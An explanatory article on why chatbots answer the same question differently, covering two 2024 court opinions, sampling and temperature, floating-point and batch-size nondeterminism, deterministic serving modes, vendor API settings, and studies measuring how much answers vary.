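# Why chatbots give different answers to the same question, and what people believe about them

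## What do people expect of software, and how does a chatbot differ?

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, is a product that answers questions in ordinary language. It is built around a language model, a program trained on text that assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, either a word or part of a word. A chatbot often gives two different answers when asked the same question twice. Most people's experience of computers leads them to expect the same answer each time. A pocket calculator or a spreadsheet formula, for example, is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. People who notice a chatbot's answers changing therefore have to decide what the change means, and careful people have reached very different conclusions.

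### Two court opinions from 2024

In opinions published five weeks apart, one American judge took this variation as a reason to distrust chatbots, and another came to see it as a point in their favour.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), Jonathan Schopf, the judge for wills and estates in Saratoga County, New York, ruled on a family dispute over a trust. Owen Weber, who received the trust's income, complained that his aunt, the trustee, had kept a house in the Bahamas when she should have sold it and invested the money. His expert witness estimated the loss by assuming that the house was sold in 2004 and $250,000 was invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. The expert testified that he had cross-checked his calculations with Copilot, but he could not recall what he had typed or explain how Copilot arrived at an answer.

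So the judge asked Copilot, on a court computer, for the value of $250,000 invested in that fund from December 31, 2004 through January 31, 2021, and got $949,070.97. The same question on two other court computers gave $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf granted that the differences were not large, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called into question Copilot's reliability and accuracy as a source of evidence.

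That remark was part of his reasoning. His formal holding was that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that the evidence should go through a Frye hearing, where a court asks whether the relevant field generally accepts the method. The three numbers did not decide the case either. He had already rejected the expert's calculations on other grounds, including a start date more than three years too early, and he denied all of the nephew's objections. He also did not establish why the numbers differed. The differences could have come from random choice in composing each reply or from different web pages retrieved for each one. Because he ran the question only once on each of three machines, he could not separate the effect of the machine from chance.

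The investment question has one right answer, give or take conventions about dividends and tax, and it can be approximated. Total Real Returns, a website that tabulates the yearly returns of funds, has figures for this fund that compound to about $833,000 at the end of 2020, before tax and with all dividends reinvested. Copilot's three figures lie within 0.3% of one another, but all seem to be about 14% too high. The remaining month can hardly account for the difference, since the fund took all of 2021 to gain 14%. Compounding to the end of 2021 gives roughly $950,000, so Copilot may have counted a year too many, though nobody can now check. The judge noticed the small disagreement between the answers, but comparing them could not have revealed the larger error that all three shared.

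In the other case, Joseph Deleon pointed a gun at a convenience-store cashier across the counter, took the money and left, all within about a minute. Nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a heavier sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone. In *United States v. Deleon*, Rosenbaum (2024) wrote for a three-judge federal appeals panel that upheld the heavier sentence because the court's earlier decisions required it, although all three judges thought those decisions were wrong.

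One of the three, Kevin Newsom, added a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the outcome. Later courts don't have to follow it, and the chatbot answers in it had no effect on Deleon's sentence. Newsom was interested in "ordinary meaning", the sense that ordinary readers would give to the words of a law. This meaning can matter a great deal in court. *Prompting from the bench*, a 2025 paper on language models and legal interpretation, lists Supreme Court cases about the phrase "because of sex" and the word "firearm". As far as Newsom knew, no reputable dictionary defined "physically restrained" as a phrase. He asked ChatGPT what the phrase ordinarily means, then asked Claude, and then, for no reason he could remember, asked Claude again. Claude's second answer was shorter than its first and gave fewer examples.

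This "spooked" him, since a printed dictionary does not change within a few seconds. Repeating the question was also a poor test, as he concedes in a footnote, because he did so in the same chat, where the earlier exchange could influence the reply. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, using a new chat each time. The wording varied across the 30 answers, but he found a "common core" in the idea that restraint requires tangible force, applied by a body or an object. He concluded that the variation was nothing to worry about. Companies set their chatbots to vary somewhat by default, and if every speaker of American English were asked the same question, their answers would also differ slightly.

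The judges asked different kinds of question. When three answers to a sum disagree, at least two of them are wrong. A question about usage has no single correct answer, because people use a phrase in somewhat different ways, and a good account of its meaning would include how much they differ. We can therefore accept both judges' reactions, each for his own question. Some questions don't fit neatly into either kind. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Joshua Deahl, a judge on the D.C. Court of Appeals, tested a claim about "common knowledge" by asking a model whether it harms a dog to be shut in a car for more than an hour when the temperature outside is 98 degrees. One answer from a model does not separate whether the heat harms the dog, which is a matter of fact, from whether everybody knows it does, which is a matter of what people believe.

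Newsom's reading depends on a chatbot's answers varying in the way that speakers' answers do, and he did not show this. The fact that both vary is not enough. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, objects that nobody has given a basis for treating the replies of one model, with one set of training data, as a broad survey. The appendix to the concurrence gives this objection some support, because all ten of Gemini's answers open with the same nineteen-word sentence, which ten strangers would not do. Newsom himself also mentions that turning down a setting makes a model's answers nearly identical, although the variation among English speakers stays the same.

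Some of the answers also differ in substance. Four of Claude's ten answers give blocking a person's path as an example of physical restraint, and three don't mention blocking or barriers. This difference did not matter in Deleon's case, but it might matter in a robbery where the gunman stood in the doorway. A judge who asked only once would get one of these lists by chance and would not know which.

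Engel and McAdams, in a paper that Newsom cites, argue that a distribution of replies is better evidence of ordinary meaning than a single "best" reply. They asked an older ChatGPT model whether a bus, a bicycle, a skateboard and other things count as a "vehicle", ran each prompt 100 times, and compared the results with a survey that had put the same questions to more than 2,800 English speakers. Some ways of asking gave results that did not match the survey well. The one that worked best asked about belief and took the reply on a rating scale. On this evidence, the variation in a model's replies can be informative about the variation in people's answers, but only after someone has compared the two, and the comparison holds only for the way of asking that was tested.

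### Written rules and next tokens

The investment sum shows how a conventional program differs from a language model. To answer it, a programmer writes down the steps: start with $250,000, multiply by one plus the first year's return, multiply the result by one plus the next year's return, and so on until the end date. The computer carries out only those steps. If the answer is wrong, somebody can find the mistake by checking the rules and the table of returns. A correct answer will stay correct as long as nobody changes the rules or the table.

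The language model behind Copilot works by computing probabilities, not by following a rule that someone wrote about mutual funds. Such a model takes in its context, which is everything it is given when it answers, including the question, any hidden instructions and any retrieved text. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The chatbot's software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. For example, if the answer so far reads "The term refers to the", the model might give "act" a probability of 60% and "use" 30%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are invented). Chatbots usually pick partly at random, so one run may continue with "act" and another with "use". Each chosen token becomes part of the context for everything that follows, so the two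 answers become more different as they continue.

A dollar amount in an answer is also a string of tokens, and a model can generate it like any other text, without doing the arithmetic as a calculator would. Many chatbots can instead pass the arithmetic to a conventional program, where the same inputs always give the same result. But the model's output still determines those inputs, and a wrong end date or table of returns will produce a number that is precise and repeatable but wrong.

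For a time, Excel had a COPILOT function that sent a typed request to a language model and put the reply in a cell. These cells could sit next to cells with ordinary formulas such as SUM, and both kinds began with an equals sign and displayed a result. In its instructions, Microsoft called the function "non-deterministic", warned that it could return different results on recalculation, and told users to choose Excel's own formulas for any task that needed accuracy or reproducibility. It also advised against using the function for legal documents or financial reporting. The function was a preview feature, and according to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* it has been unavailable since September 14, 2026, although Excel still has a Copilot pane for similar requests.

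### Mental models, folk theories and anthropomorphism

Few people who use a device know its inner workings, but they mostly get by with a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves, which they use to predict it and decide what to do. Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, take the idea from Donald Norman, a researcher on design and psychology, who argued that people build mental models of a thing by using it. When Liu and colleagues interviewed eight artists and hobbyists about AI image tools, they found that people learned mostly by trial and error and ended up with partial mental models. One participant, baffled by the labels, typed in the box that looked "like it's for typing".

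Trial and error works well on a deterministic program, because when a user changes one thing and the result changes, the first change is the likely cause. The method misleads with a tool whose output varies on its own. A person who rewords a request and gets a better result will tend to credit the new wording, though repeating the old wording might have worked as well. Liu and colleagues make the related point that these tools show little of the role randomness plays, so experimenting with them can leave people with mistaken ideas about how they work.

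The two judges also had different mental models of a chatbot. Schopf tested Copilot as one would test a calculator, by entering the same sum on several machines. Newsom first thought of a chatbot as a dictionary, and the variation in its answers alarmed him. He was no longer alarmed once he thought of it as a street survey.

Researchers use the term "folk theory" for an informal explanation of how a technology works that many people share. A familiar example is the belief that a thermostat works like a tap, so that setting it far above the wanted temperature will warm a cold room sooner. In most homes it does not, because the heater runs at the same rate until the room reaches the setting. People keep believing the theory because it is harmless and the room does get warm. A folk theory about chatbots might be that the model learns from each question and gives a better answer next time. Newsom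 took care to reject this theory. Earlier messages in a chat do affect later replies, but they do not change the underlying model.

Many informal explanations of chatbots involve anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as intention, feeling or character to something that is not human. Newsom wondered about Claude's "failure (inability? refusal?)" to repeat itself, and refusal, taken literally, requires intention. Schopf asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, received a reply recommending expert review, and wrote that "even Copilot itself self-checks". The reply is not evidence that Copilot checked anything. Wording alone does not reveal what either writer believed, since people say that a car refuses to start without believing that it has a will.

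### Ordinary software varies too

The belief that software always repeats itself is a mental model, and it is only partly accurate. Two people who type the same words into a search engine may see different rankings, depending on where they are and what they have searched for before. A social media feed changes order between visits. Some programs contain timing bugs, in which two parts run at once and the result depends on which finishes first. Much of this variation comes from inputs the user doesn't see, since a search engine uses the place, the time and the user's history as well as the words typed. People seem to have grown used to the variation, and few would call a search engine broken because a result dropped from third to fifth overnight.

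Some software uses chance on purpose, even when the stakes are high. Two years before the Copilot ruling, New York's highest court upheld the use of one such program, TrueAllele, in a murder trial (*People v Wakefield*, DiFiore, 2022). TrueAllele works out whose DNA may be in a mixed sample. It uses a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the possible combinations in a long series of random steps and estimates how probable each one is. Two runs on the same sample may therefore not agree exactly. The analyst checks whether the runs agree and can order more computation if they don't.

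*A collaborative study on the precision of the Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Riman, Bright and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the results of programs of this type vary. Three laboratories, including the FBI's, analysed the same DNA files with the same software version and settings, but on different computers and with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random sequence. Changing the computer added no variation, so the researchers could measure the variation from the random steps alone, which was not possible with Schopf's three queries.

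He cited the TrueAllele decision as a contrast. The trial court in that case had held a full hearing, with testimony on the mathematics and about 25 validation studies, many of them on samples whose contributors the testers already knew. Judge Rivera, who agreed only with the result in *Wakefield*, objected that the program's code was secret and that people with an interest in it had carried out the validation. The two sides disagreed about who had tested the program and how openly, but neither treated randomness as disqualifying. In the Weber trust case, nobody had offered any test of Copilot.

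## Why does the same prompt give different answers?

A chatbot's answers to the same prompt, meaning the text a user sends, vary for largely unrelated reasons. The software picks tokens at random. The chips that run the model round their sums in ways that depend on how busy the server is. The product around the model may also add different material to the prompt each time. A setting that removes one of these causes can leave the others in place. For example, even with the random choice of tokens turned off, an answer may change because a web page added to the prompt has changed.

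If somebody asks a chatbot a question twice, a minute apart, both answers normally come from the same model with the same weights, the numbers that training sets and the model computes with. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a copyright article with a technical introduction, distinguishes the model from the decoding procedure, the rule for choosing a token from the model's probabilities.

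### Scores, probabilities and temperature

At each step the model computes a score for every token it can produce. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a formula known as softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The denominator is the sum of the numerators for all the tokens.

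Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, each score is divided by 0.5, which doubles it. The exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the first token's probability rises to about 0.87.

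| Score | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Temperature changes how much more likely the top token is than the others, but never the tokens' ranking. With these three tokens, two separate runs would pick the same one about 51% of the time at temperature 1 and about 77% at temperature 0.5.

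The formula does not work at temperature 0, because it would divide by zero. But the top token's probability approaches 1 as the temperature falls, so software treats a setting of 0 as greedy decoding and always takes the most probable token. Removing the randomness this way does not necessarily produce the model's most probable answer, because greedy decoding compares only the candidates for the next token. Suppose the first token is A with probability 60% or B with probability 40%. No continuation of A has more than a 10% chance, but one continuation of B has a 90% chance. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer with an overall probability of at most 6%, while the best answer starting with B has a probability of 36%.

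Most interfaces that sample also cut off the improbable tokens. A model chooses from many thousands of tokens, and even if each unsuitable one has a tiny probability, together they would come up fairly often in a long answer. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a chosen total p. Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values* gives an example in which tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a top-p of 0.5 keeps A and B and excludes C. Google Cloud first applies top-k, a cruder cutoff that keeps a fixed number of tokens, then top-p, and then uses temperature to choose among the tokens that remain. Because of such cutoffs, some answers with a nonzero probability under the model will never appear, however often somebody asks.

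The random choice depends on a sequence of numbers that starts from a seed, as in the DNA programs. If the seed and everything else stay the same, the sequence repeats and so does the answer. By default, Google Cloud uses a new random seed for each request, so repeated requests get different random numbers.

Companies have published little about why they want the randomness. Google has given the most specific reason. Its *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0, and Google Cloud's Gemini 3 prompting guide warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, particularly in mathematics and reasoning. Looping can occur because once a sentence has appeared twice, a third appearance becomes more probable. A program that always takes the most probable token cannot break this pattern, but a random draw eventually will.

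Randomness also makes it worthwhile to try again. If a model solves a particular problem in 30% of its attempts, five attempts will include at least one success about 83% of the time, which is useful if somebody can recognise the right answer. If the model gave the same answer every time, the extra attempts wouldn't help. People who ask for another version of a wedding toast also expect it to be different.

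### How one different token changes the rest

Small chances of divergence add up quickly over a long answer. If two runs have a 1% chance of choosing differently at each token, they agree on the first 69 tokens about half the time, and on all 500 tokens of a longish answer only about 0.7% of the time (0.99^500). If the chance were 0.1%, they would agree on all 500 tokens about 61% of the time. These per-token chances no longer apply after the first difference, because the two runs are then continuing different texts.

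A constant 1% is a simplification. In real text, the next token is nearly certain for long stretches and highly uncertain at a few points. In an extreme case, Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", and always took the most probable token. The output matched the opening of the first Harry Potter book word for word, and the leading token had a very high probability at each step. The model has memorised that text, so random sampling would change it little. Something similar may explain why Judge Newsom's ten Gemini answers all opened with the same sentence.

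Matching in full is also a very strict standard, since two runs don't match if one has "film" where the other has "movie". The next section reports what researchers have found about how often the differences affect the substance.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw, because the arithmetic can come out slightly differently from run to run.

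Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest, a method known as floating point. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab shuffled eight numbers whose true sum is zero 10,000 times and added them up in each order. They got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. A large model needs billions of additions to produce a single token.

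The graphics chips (GPUs) that run language models do thousands of calculations at once, but when they run a model, the order in which they add up the results doesn't normally depend on which calculation finishes first. Many programmers thought it did, and that this was why the order changed from one run to the next. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post about the article, admits to having shared this view. Thinking Machines Lab tested it by multiplying the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, and the results were identical to the last bit. Some GPU operations do depend on which part finishes first, but the computation that takes a language model from its context to its scores normally uses none of them.

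The actual cause is the changing number of requests from other users. A server groups requests from many people into a batch and runs them through the model together, which is far more efficient than running them one at a time. The size of the batch depends on how many requests are coming in, and the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, known as kernels, adjust to that size. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each sum to one of the chip's cores, which adds it from beginning to end. When the batch is small, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum into pieces, has several cores add one piece each, and then adds the subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, which can change the last digits of the result.

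Ordinary kernels lack batch invariance, which means that a request's result can depend on how many other requests the server processes with it, though not on their text. The server is deterministic in the sense that it would return exactly the same answers if someone replayed exactly the same requests from all the users at once. But it is not deterministic from one user's point of view, because the user can neither see nor control the traffic.

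A difference in the last digits matters only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes two greedy runs that produced identical text up to a certain point and then diverged. In one run, the next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%.

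Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same answer either. One common way to sample is to give each token its own stretch of the range from 0 to 1, draw a number in that range, and pick the token whose stretch contains it. A fixed seed produces the same number each time, but rounding can shift the boundaries, so a number very close to a boundary may fall in a different token's stretch.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching in full. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They first differed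 at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Both continuations are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment counted different texts, so the 80 texts may not give 80 different accounts of Feynman's life. It also used only one prompt and one model, so the number 80 doesn't generalize. The experiment does establish the cause of the variation, because when the researchers replaced the ordinary kernels with batch-invariant ones and repeated the test, all 1,000 answers were identical.

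The replacement kernels add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest case was attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, because its sums grow with the length of the text. Depending on the current load, a standard kernel might split 1,000 items into four pieces of 250. The new one always uses pieces of 256, with the remaining 232 items in the last piece, so the boundaries don't change with the load.

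This slows the software, because the kernels can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. On a smaller model, with one GPU and 1,000 short requests, the standard software took 26 seconds. The deterministic version, which the team had put little effort into tuning, took 55 seconds at first and 42 after they improved its attention kernel.

### Number formats and reasoning models

Rounding matters less when the computer keeps more digits. Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that holds between two and three significant decimal digits. The 32-bit format FP32 holds about seven. To test how much difference this makes, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on mathematics and programming problems. They used 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

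One of the models was a small reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it gave diverging answers to over 90% in BF16 but only 2.2% in FP32. On a contest set of 30 harder problems, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems. The length of its answers to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, both figures fell to zero.

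The two models without long reasoning varied less, with standard deviations in accuracy of just under 2 points on the same contest set. Reasoning models write more tokens, so their answers have more chances to diverge, and Yuan and colleagues also found that these models' two most likely tokens were often nearly tied. However, the researchers let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and stopped the others at 2,048, so the comparison between long and short answers isn't entirely fair. All four models were also small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion weights, so these percentages may not hold for the models behind today's chatbots. The mechanism should still apply wherever a model uses low-precision arithmetic and produces long chains of tokens.

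Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from their paper, without naming the source, to illustrate the mistaken explanation about calculations finishing in random order. The paper's measurements are still valid because the researchers changed batch size and hardware directly and recorded what happened, which does not depend on why the order of addition changed.

Adding numbers in a fixed order stops rounding from flipping near-ties, but only on one combination of hardware and software, since another type of GPU may add in a different order. With more digits, rounding rarely flips a near-tie, but it still can because the order varies. The extra digits in FP32 also double memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers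 diverged.

### Deterministic modes in serving software

Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes built on batch-invariant kernels. Much of the demand comes from people who train models rather than chat with them. In reinforcement learning, a server runs the model to generate answers, and a trainer then adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers were. If the trainer's arithmetic differs slightly from the server's, they can compute different probabilities for the same token. Thinking Machines Lab found that this mismatch could make training collapse partway through, and that training ran smoothly once the two sets of results matched bit for bit. vLLM's *Batch invariance* lists this kind of training among the uses of its mode, along with testing and validation in large systems.

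Under standard settings, the same prompt can still give different answers. In *Detent* (November 2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues ran SGLang with greedy decoding on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. When they changed only the load on the server, the final answers to 33 problems (2.5%) changed. Such changes are infrequent on easy problems like these.

The deterministic modes do not yet cover every case. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested them in September by comparing the models' raw scores bit for bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes produced mismatches in every category with both attention methods tested. The batch is only one thing that varies on a busy server. The software may also process a long prompt in one piece or several, and it may reuse earlier work on a prompt that starts the same way. For Gemma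 in vLLM's deterministic mode, the scores matched in none of 90 comparisons between different ways of splitting a prompt. A chatbot user may not notice these mismatches, because two sets of scores can differ in the last bit and still lead to the same token. Qin and colleagues also say that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug.

Speed is the larger obstacle. The cost depends heavily on the workload, and each of these measurements comes from a team that was proposing something faster:

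- *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch in which a single request needs a deterministic answer. The whole batch then has to use the slower kernels, and its output rate falls by 56%.
- *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74% in the number of tokens a server can produce.
- Xin and colleagues found that the existing modes took between 1.59 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings.

In January, *LLM-42* suggested that such slowdowns may be why people mostly used deterministic modes for debugging and verification rather than to serve customers. Faster systems could change that. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation comes from the software switching between them as the load changes. Their system fixes the choice of kernel in advance, and takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings. Qin and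 colleagues provided a stronger guarantee, a machine-checked proof that scheduling and reuse of earlier work cannot change the scores. Their system passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, but it is slower than the standard modes.

### What commercial interfaces allow

Anyone who runs an open model can switch such a mode on. Customers of the large AI companies can use only the controls the company offers, and the companies have been removing controls from several recent models. These controls are part of the API, the interface through which developers' programs send requests. The ordinary chat apps generally do not show them.

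Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's API has returned an error if a developer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Anthropic's *Migration guide* notes that temperature 0, which some developers had used to get the same answer every time, "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Google began ignoring the same three settings with Gemini 3.6 Flash and plans to return an error in later generations. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, does not let users change the temperature of Kimi K2.6.

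OpenAI's support for such controls is less consistent. Its *Advanced usage* describes outputs as non-deterministic by default and offers a seed setting for "(mostly) deterministic" ones. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reported that the company was phasing out the setting and that its newer interface lacked it. An error message in another forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, shows that GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1. According to a user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally reject such settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts them with reasoning turned off.

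Where a seed is available, answers can still vary when it is reused. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, on OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, says this is "not uncommon" even when the reported server configuration is also the same.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores a temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, while Anthropic's own interface would return an error. Ignoring the setting is more misleading than rejecting it, because a developer who asks for temperature 0 through OpenRouter gets no error and may well believe that the setting took effect.

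Google advises developers who want more deterministic answers to write explicit rules into the instructions sent with each request, instead of using the old settings. This can help, because an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no" concentrates the probability on very few tokens, but it cannot guarantee the same answer every time. If "yes" has a probability of 95%, about one answer in twenty will still be something else.

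### The product around the model

The prompt itself may also differ even when the user sends the same message, because that message is only one part of the context. Lemley and Cooper point out that products such as ChatGPT and Claude add components that process the prompt or filter the output, and that these also affect what the user receives.

The company that runs a chatbot places hidden instructions ahead of the user's message to set the tone or the rules, and it can rewrite them at any time. This text may include the date, and the standard template for Llama 3.1 has a line for it. The same question sent on Monday and on Tuesday then has a slightly different context. That is enough to change the answer when two possible next words are almost equally likely, even if the date has nothing to do with the question.

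Many chatbots also have a memory feature, which adds notes from earlier conversations. Somebody who once mentioned being vegetarian may get different dinner suggestions than a friend who typed the same words. This variation is deliberate, and most people would probably call it useful if they knew where it came from. Answers can also vary because a search run a minute later may return different pages, as may have happened in the Weber case.

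The model may change as well, because the company decides which model a product name refers to. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model named gpt-5.6-sol. In 2026 Google moved its Antigravity agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, to Gemini 3.6 Flash. It later moved the agent to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*. The model can even differ between two requests. Claude Opus 5 has a safety filter that refuses some cybersecurity questions, and Anthropic lets developers automatically send refused requests to another model, such as the older Claude Opus 4.8. Two questions on similar topics may then get answers from different models.

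Default settings also affect the answer. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it raised the default effort level in Claude Code, its programming tool. Effort governs how many tokens a model spends on a problem. A request that leaves the thinking setting blank runs without a thinking stage on Opus 4.8 but, Anthropic warns, with one on Opus 5.

The companies announced all of these changes, but in documents for developers, which few chatbot users read. Some smaller changes get no announcement. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 guide, *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, that it might update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. It gave developers a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when the configuration does. People using the chat app don't see this code. They can notice that answers seem different, but they can't tell from a few answers whether the company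 changed something or random sampling produced different tokens, so complaints that a model "got worse" are hard to settle.

Companies eventually shut down old models. OpenAI, for example, set August 10, 2026 as the shutdown date for the model it sold as gpt-5.2-chat-latest. After a shutdown, nobody outside the company can rerun an old prompt on that model, even if they recorded the seed.

### What a deterministic mode does not give

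Qin and colleagues define a system as deterministic if, with the same model and set-up, two requests that have the same prompt and the same starting state for the random choice must produce identical scores and tokens, up to the end of the shorter answer. They note that a system can meet this definition and still produce the wrong output. If a model in a deterministic mode gets a date wrong, it will give the same wrong date every time the request is repeated.

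The definition also covers only identical prompts. "Is it safe to take these two medicines together?" and "Can I take these two medicines together?" are different strings of tokens. Even an extra space can change the tokens. The model computes new scores for each prompt, and a deterministic mode does nothing to make the answers agree. People who want consistent answers usually want them across wordings like these, and that depends on the model's training, not on the order in which a chip adds numbers.

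A deterministic mode can hide how close a model came to giving a different answer. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, "have" was more probable than "know" by a hundredth of a percentage point. A greedy, deterministic system would produce "have" every time, so a person who checked ten times would see ten identical answers and no sign of the near-tie. If the tokens had been "guilty" and "innocent", that person would have badly misjudged how close the two probabilities were. Yuan and colleagues recommend that people testing models use random sampling with many runs where resources allow, and report the average and the spread. They suggest FP32 for anyone who can do only one greedy run.

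In the Weber case, too, a deterministic mode with the same web pages in its context each time would have led Copilot to show Judge Schopf the same figure on all three computers. That figure would probably still have been too high, and he would have had one less reason to doubt it.

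## How much do the answers vary, and in what?

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether 2100 will be a leap year. One run produces "No. Century years are leap years only if 400 divides them." Another produces "2100 won't be a leap year, because it is divisible by 100 but not by 400." The wording differs, but both answers reach the same correct conclusion. If a third run produces "Yes, because 2100 is divisible by 4", the conclusion is different, and wrong.

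Answers can vary in wording, conclusion and correctness, but these do not always vary together. "2100 is a leap year" and "2100 is not a leap year" differ by one word and contradict each other. Ten runs can all reach the same wrong conclusion. Runs can also reach different conclusions that are all wrong, as probably happened with the three Copilot figures in the Weber case. Some requests, such as one for a metaphor, have no correct answer, so only the wording and the idea can vary.

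Counting different texts therefore gives a much higher number than counting different conclusions. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight common test tasks, with settings that should have removed the randomness. They recorded how often all the runs agreed in their full text and how often they agreed in the final answer. According to the summary in *PromptResponse* (2026), accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs, and the best and worst cases were up to 70% apart. These are the extremes, and on some routine work the differences hardly matter. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that 1% to 7% of outputs differed in their text under greedy decoding, but that over 99% were equivalent in meaning, as judged by a language model.

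### Questions with a right answer

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from articles in marketing and management journals was true. They counted an answer as right if it matched the article's finding. In the 2025 test, which used GPT-5 mini, the model was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. The other 13% or so got mixed answers, down from about 20% with GPT-3.5 a year earlier. A few hypotheses got "five true, five false", as Cicek put it in Washington State University's *AI gets a D*.

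More than a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong answer, and about half of those got the wrong answer every time. Cicek and colleagues emphasise the whole group and treat it as a sign of inconsistency. They advise managers to ask a question several times and compare the answers, which would catch many of the hypotheses that got both right and wrong answers, but none of those that were always answered wrongly.

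The model was also heavily biased towards answering "true". It was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. Since its overall accuracy was 80%, at least three quarters of the hypotheses must have been supported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 75%, with no variation in its answers.

When a model's answers vary, its test score depends on what counts as success. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions, 100 times each, at temperature 0, and scored the same answers against three standards.

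| Right answers required, out of 100 | Share of questions passed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30% |
| At least 90 | 36% |
| At least 51 | 47% |

The strictest standard suits a task that tolerates no errors. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly will get through 100 attempts without a mistake only about 0.6% of the time. The lowest threshold suits somebody who asks many times and takes the majority answer. Some AI evaluations are far more lenient and count a question as passed if even one attempt succeeds.

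Each question had four options, so Meincke and colleagues compare all three scores with a guessing rate of 25%, and find that GPT-4o did not significantly beat that rate at the strictest standard. This comparison is unfair to the model. Someone guessing afresh each time would have almost no chance of getting any question right 51 times out of 100, let alone 100 times. Only someone who guessed once per question and then repeated that guess would be expected to pass on 25% of the questions. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the percentages have little bearing on current chatbots, but the effect of the threshold is arithmetic and applies to any model whose answers vary.

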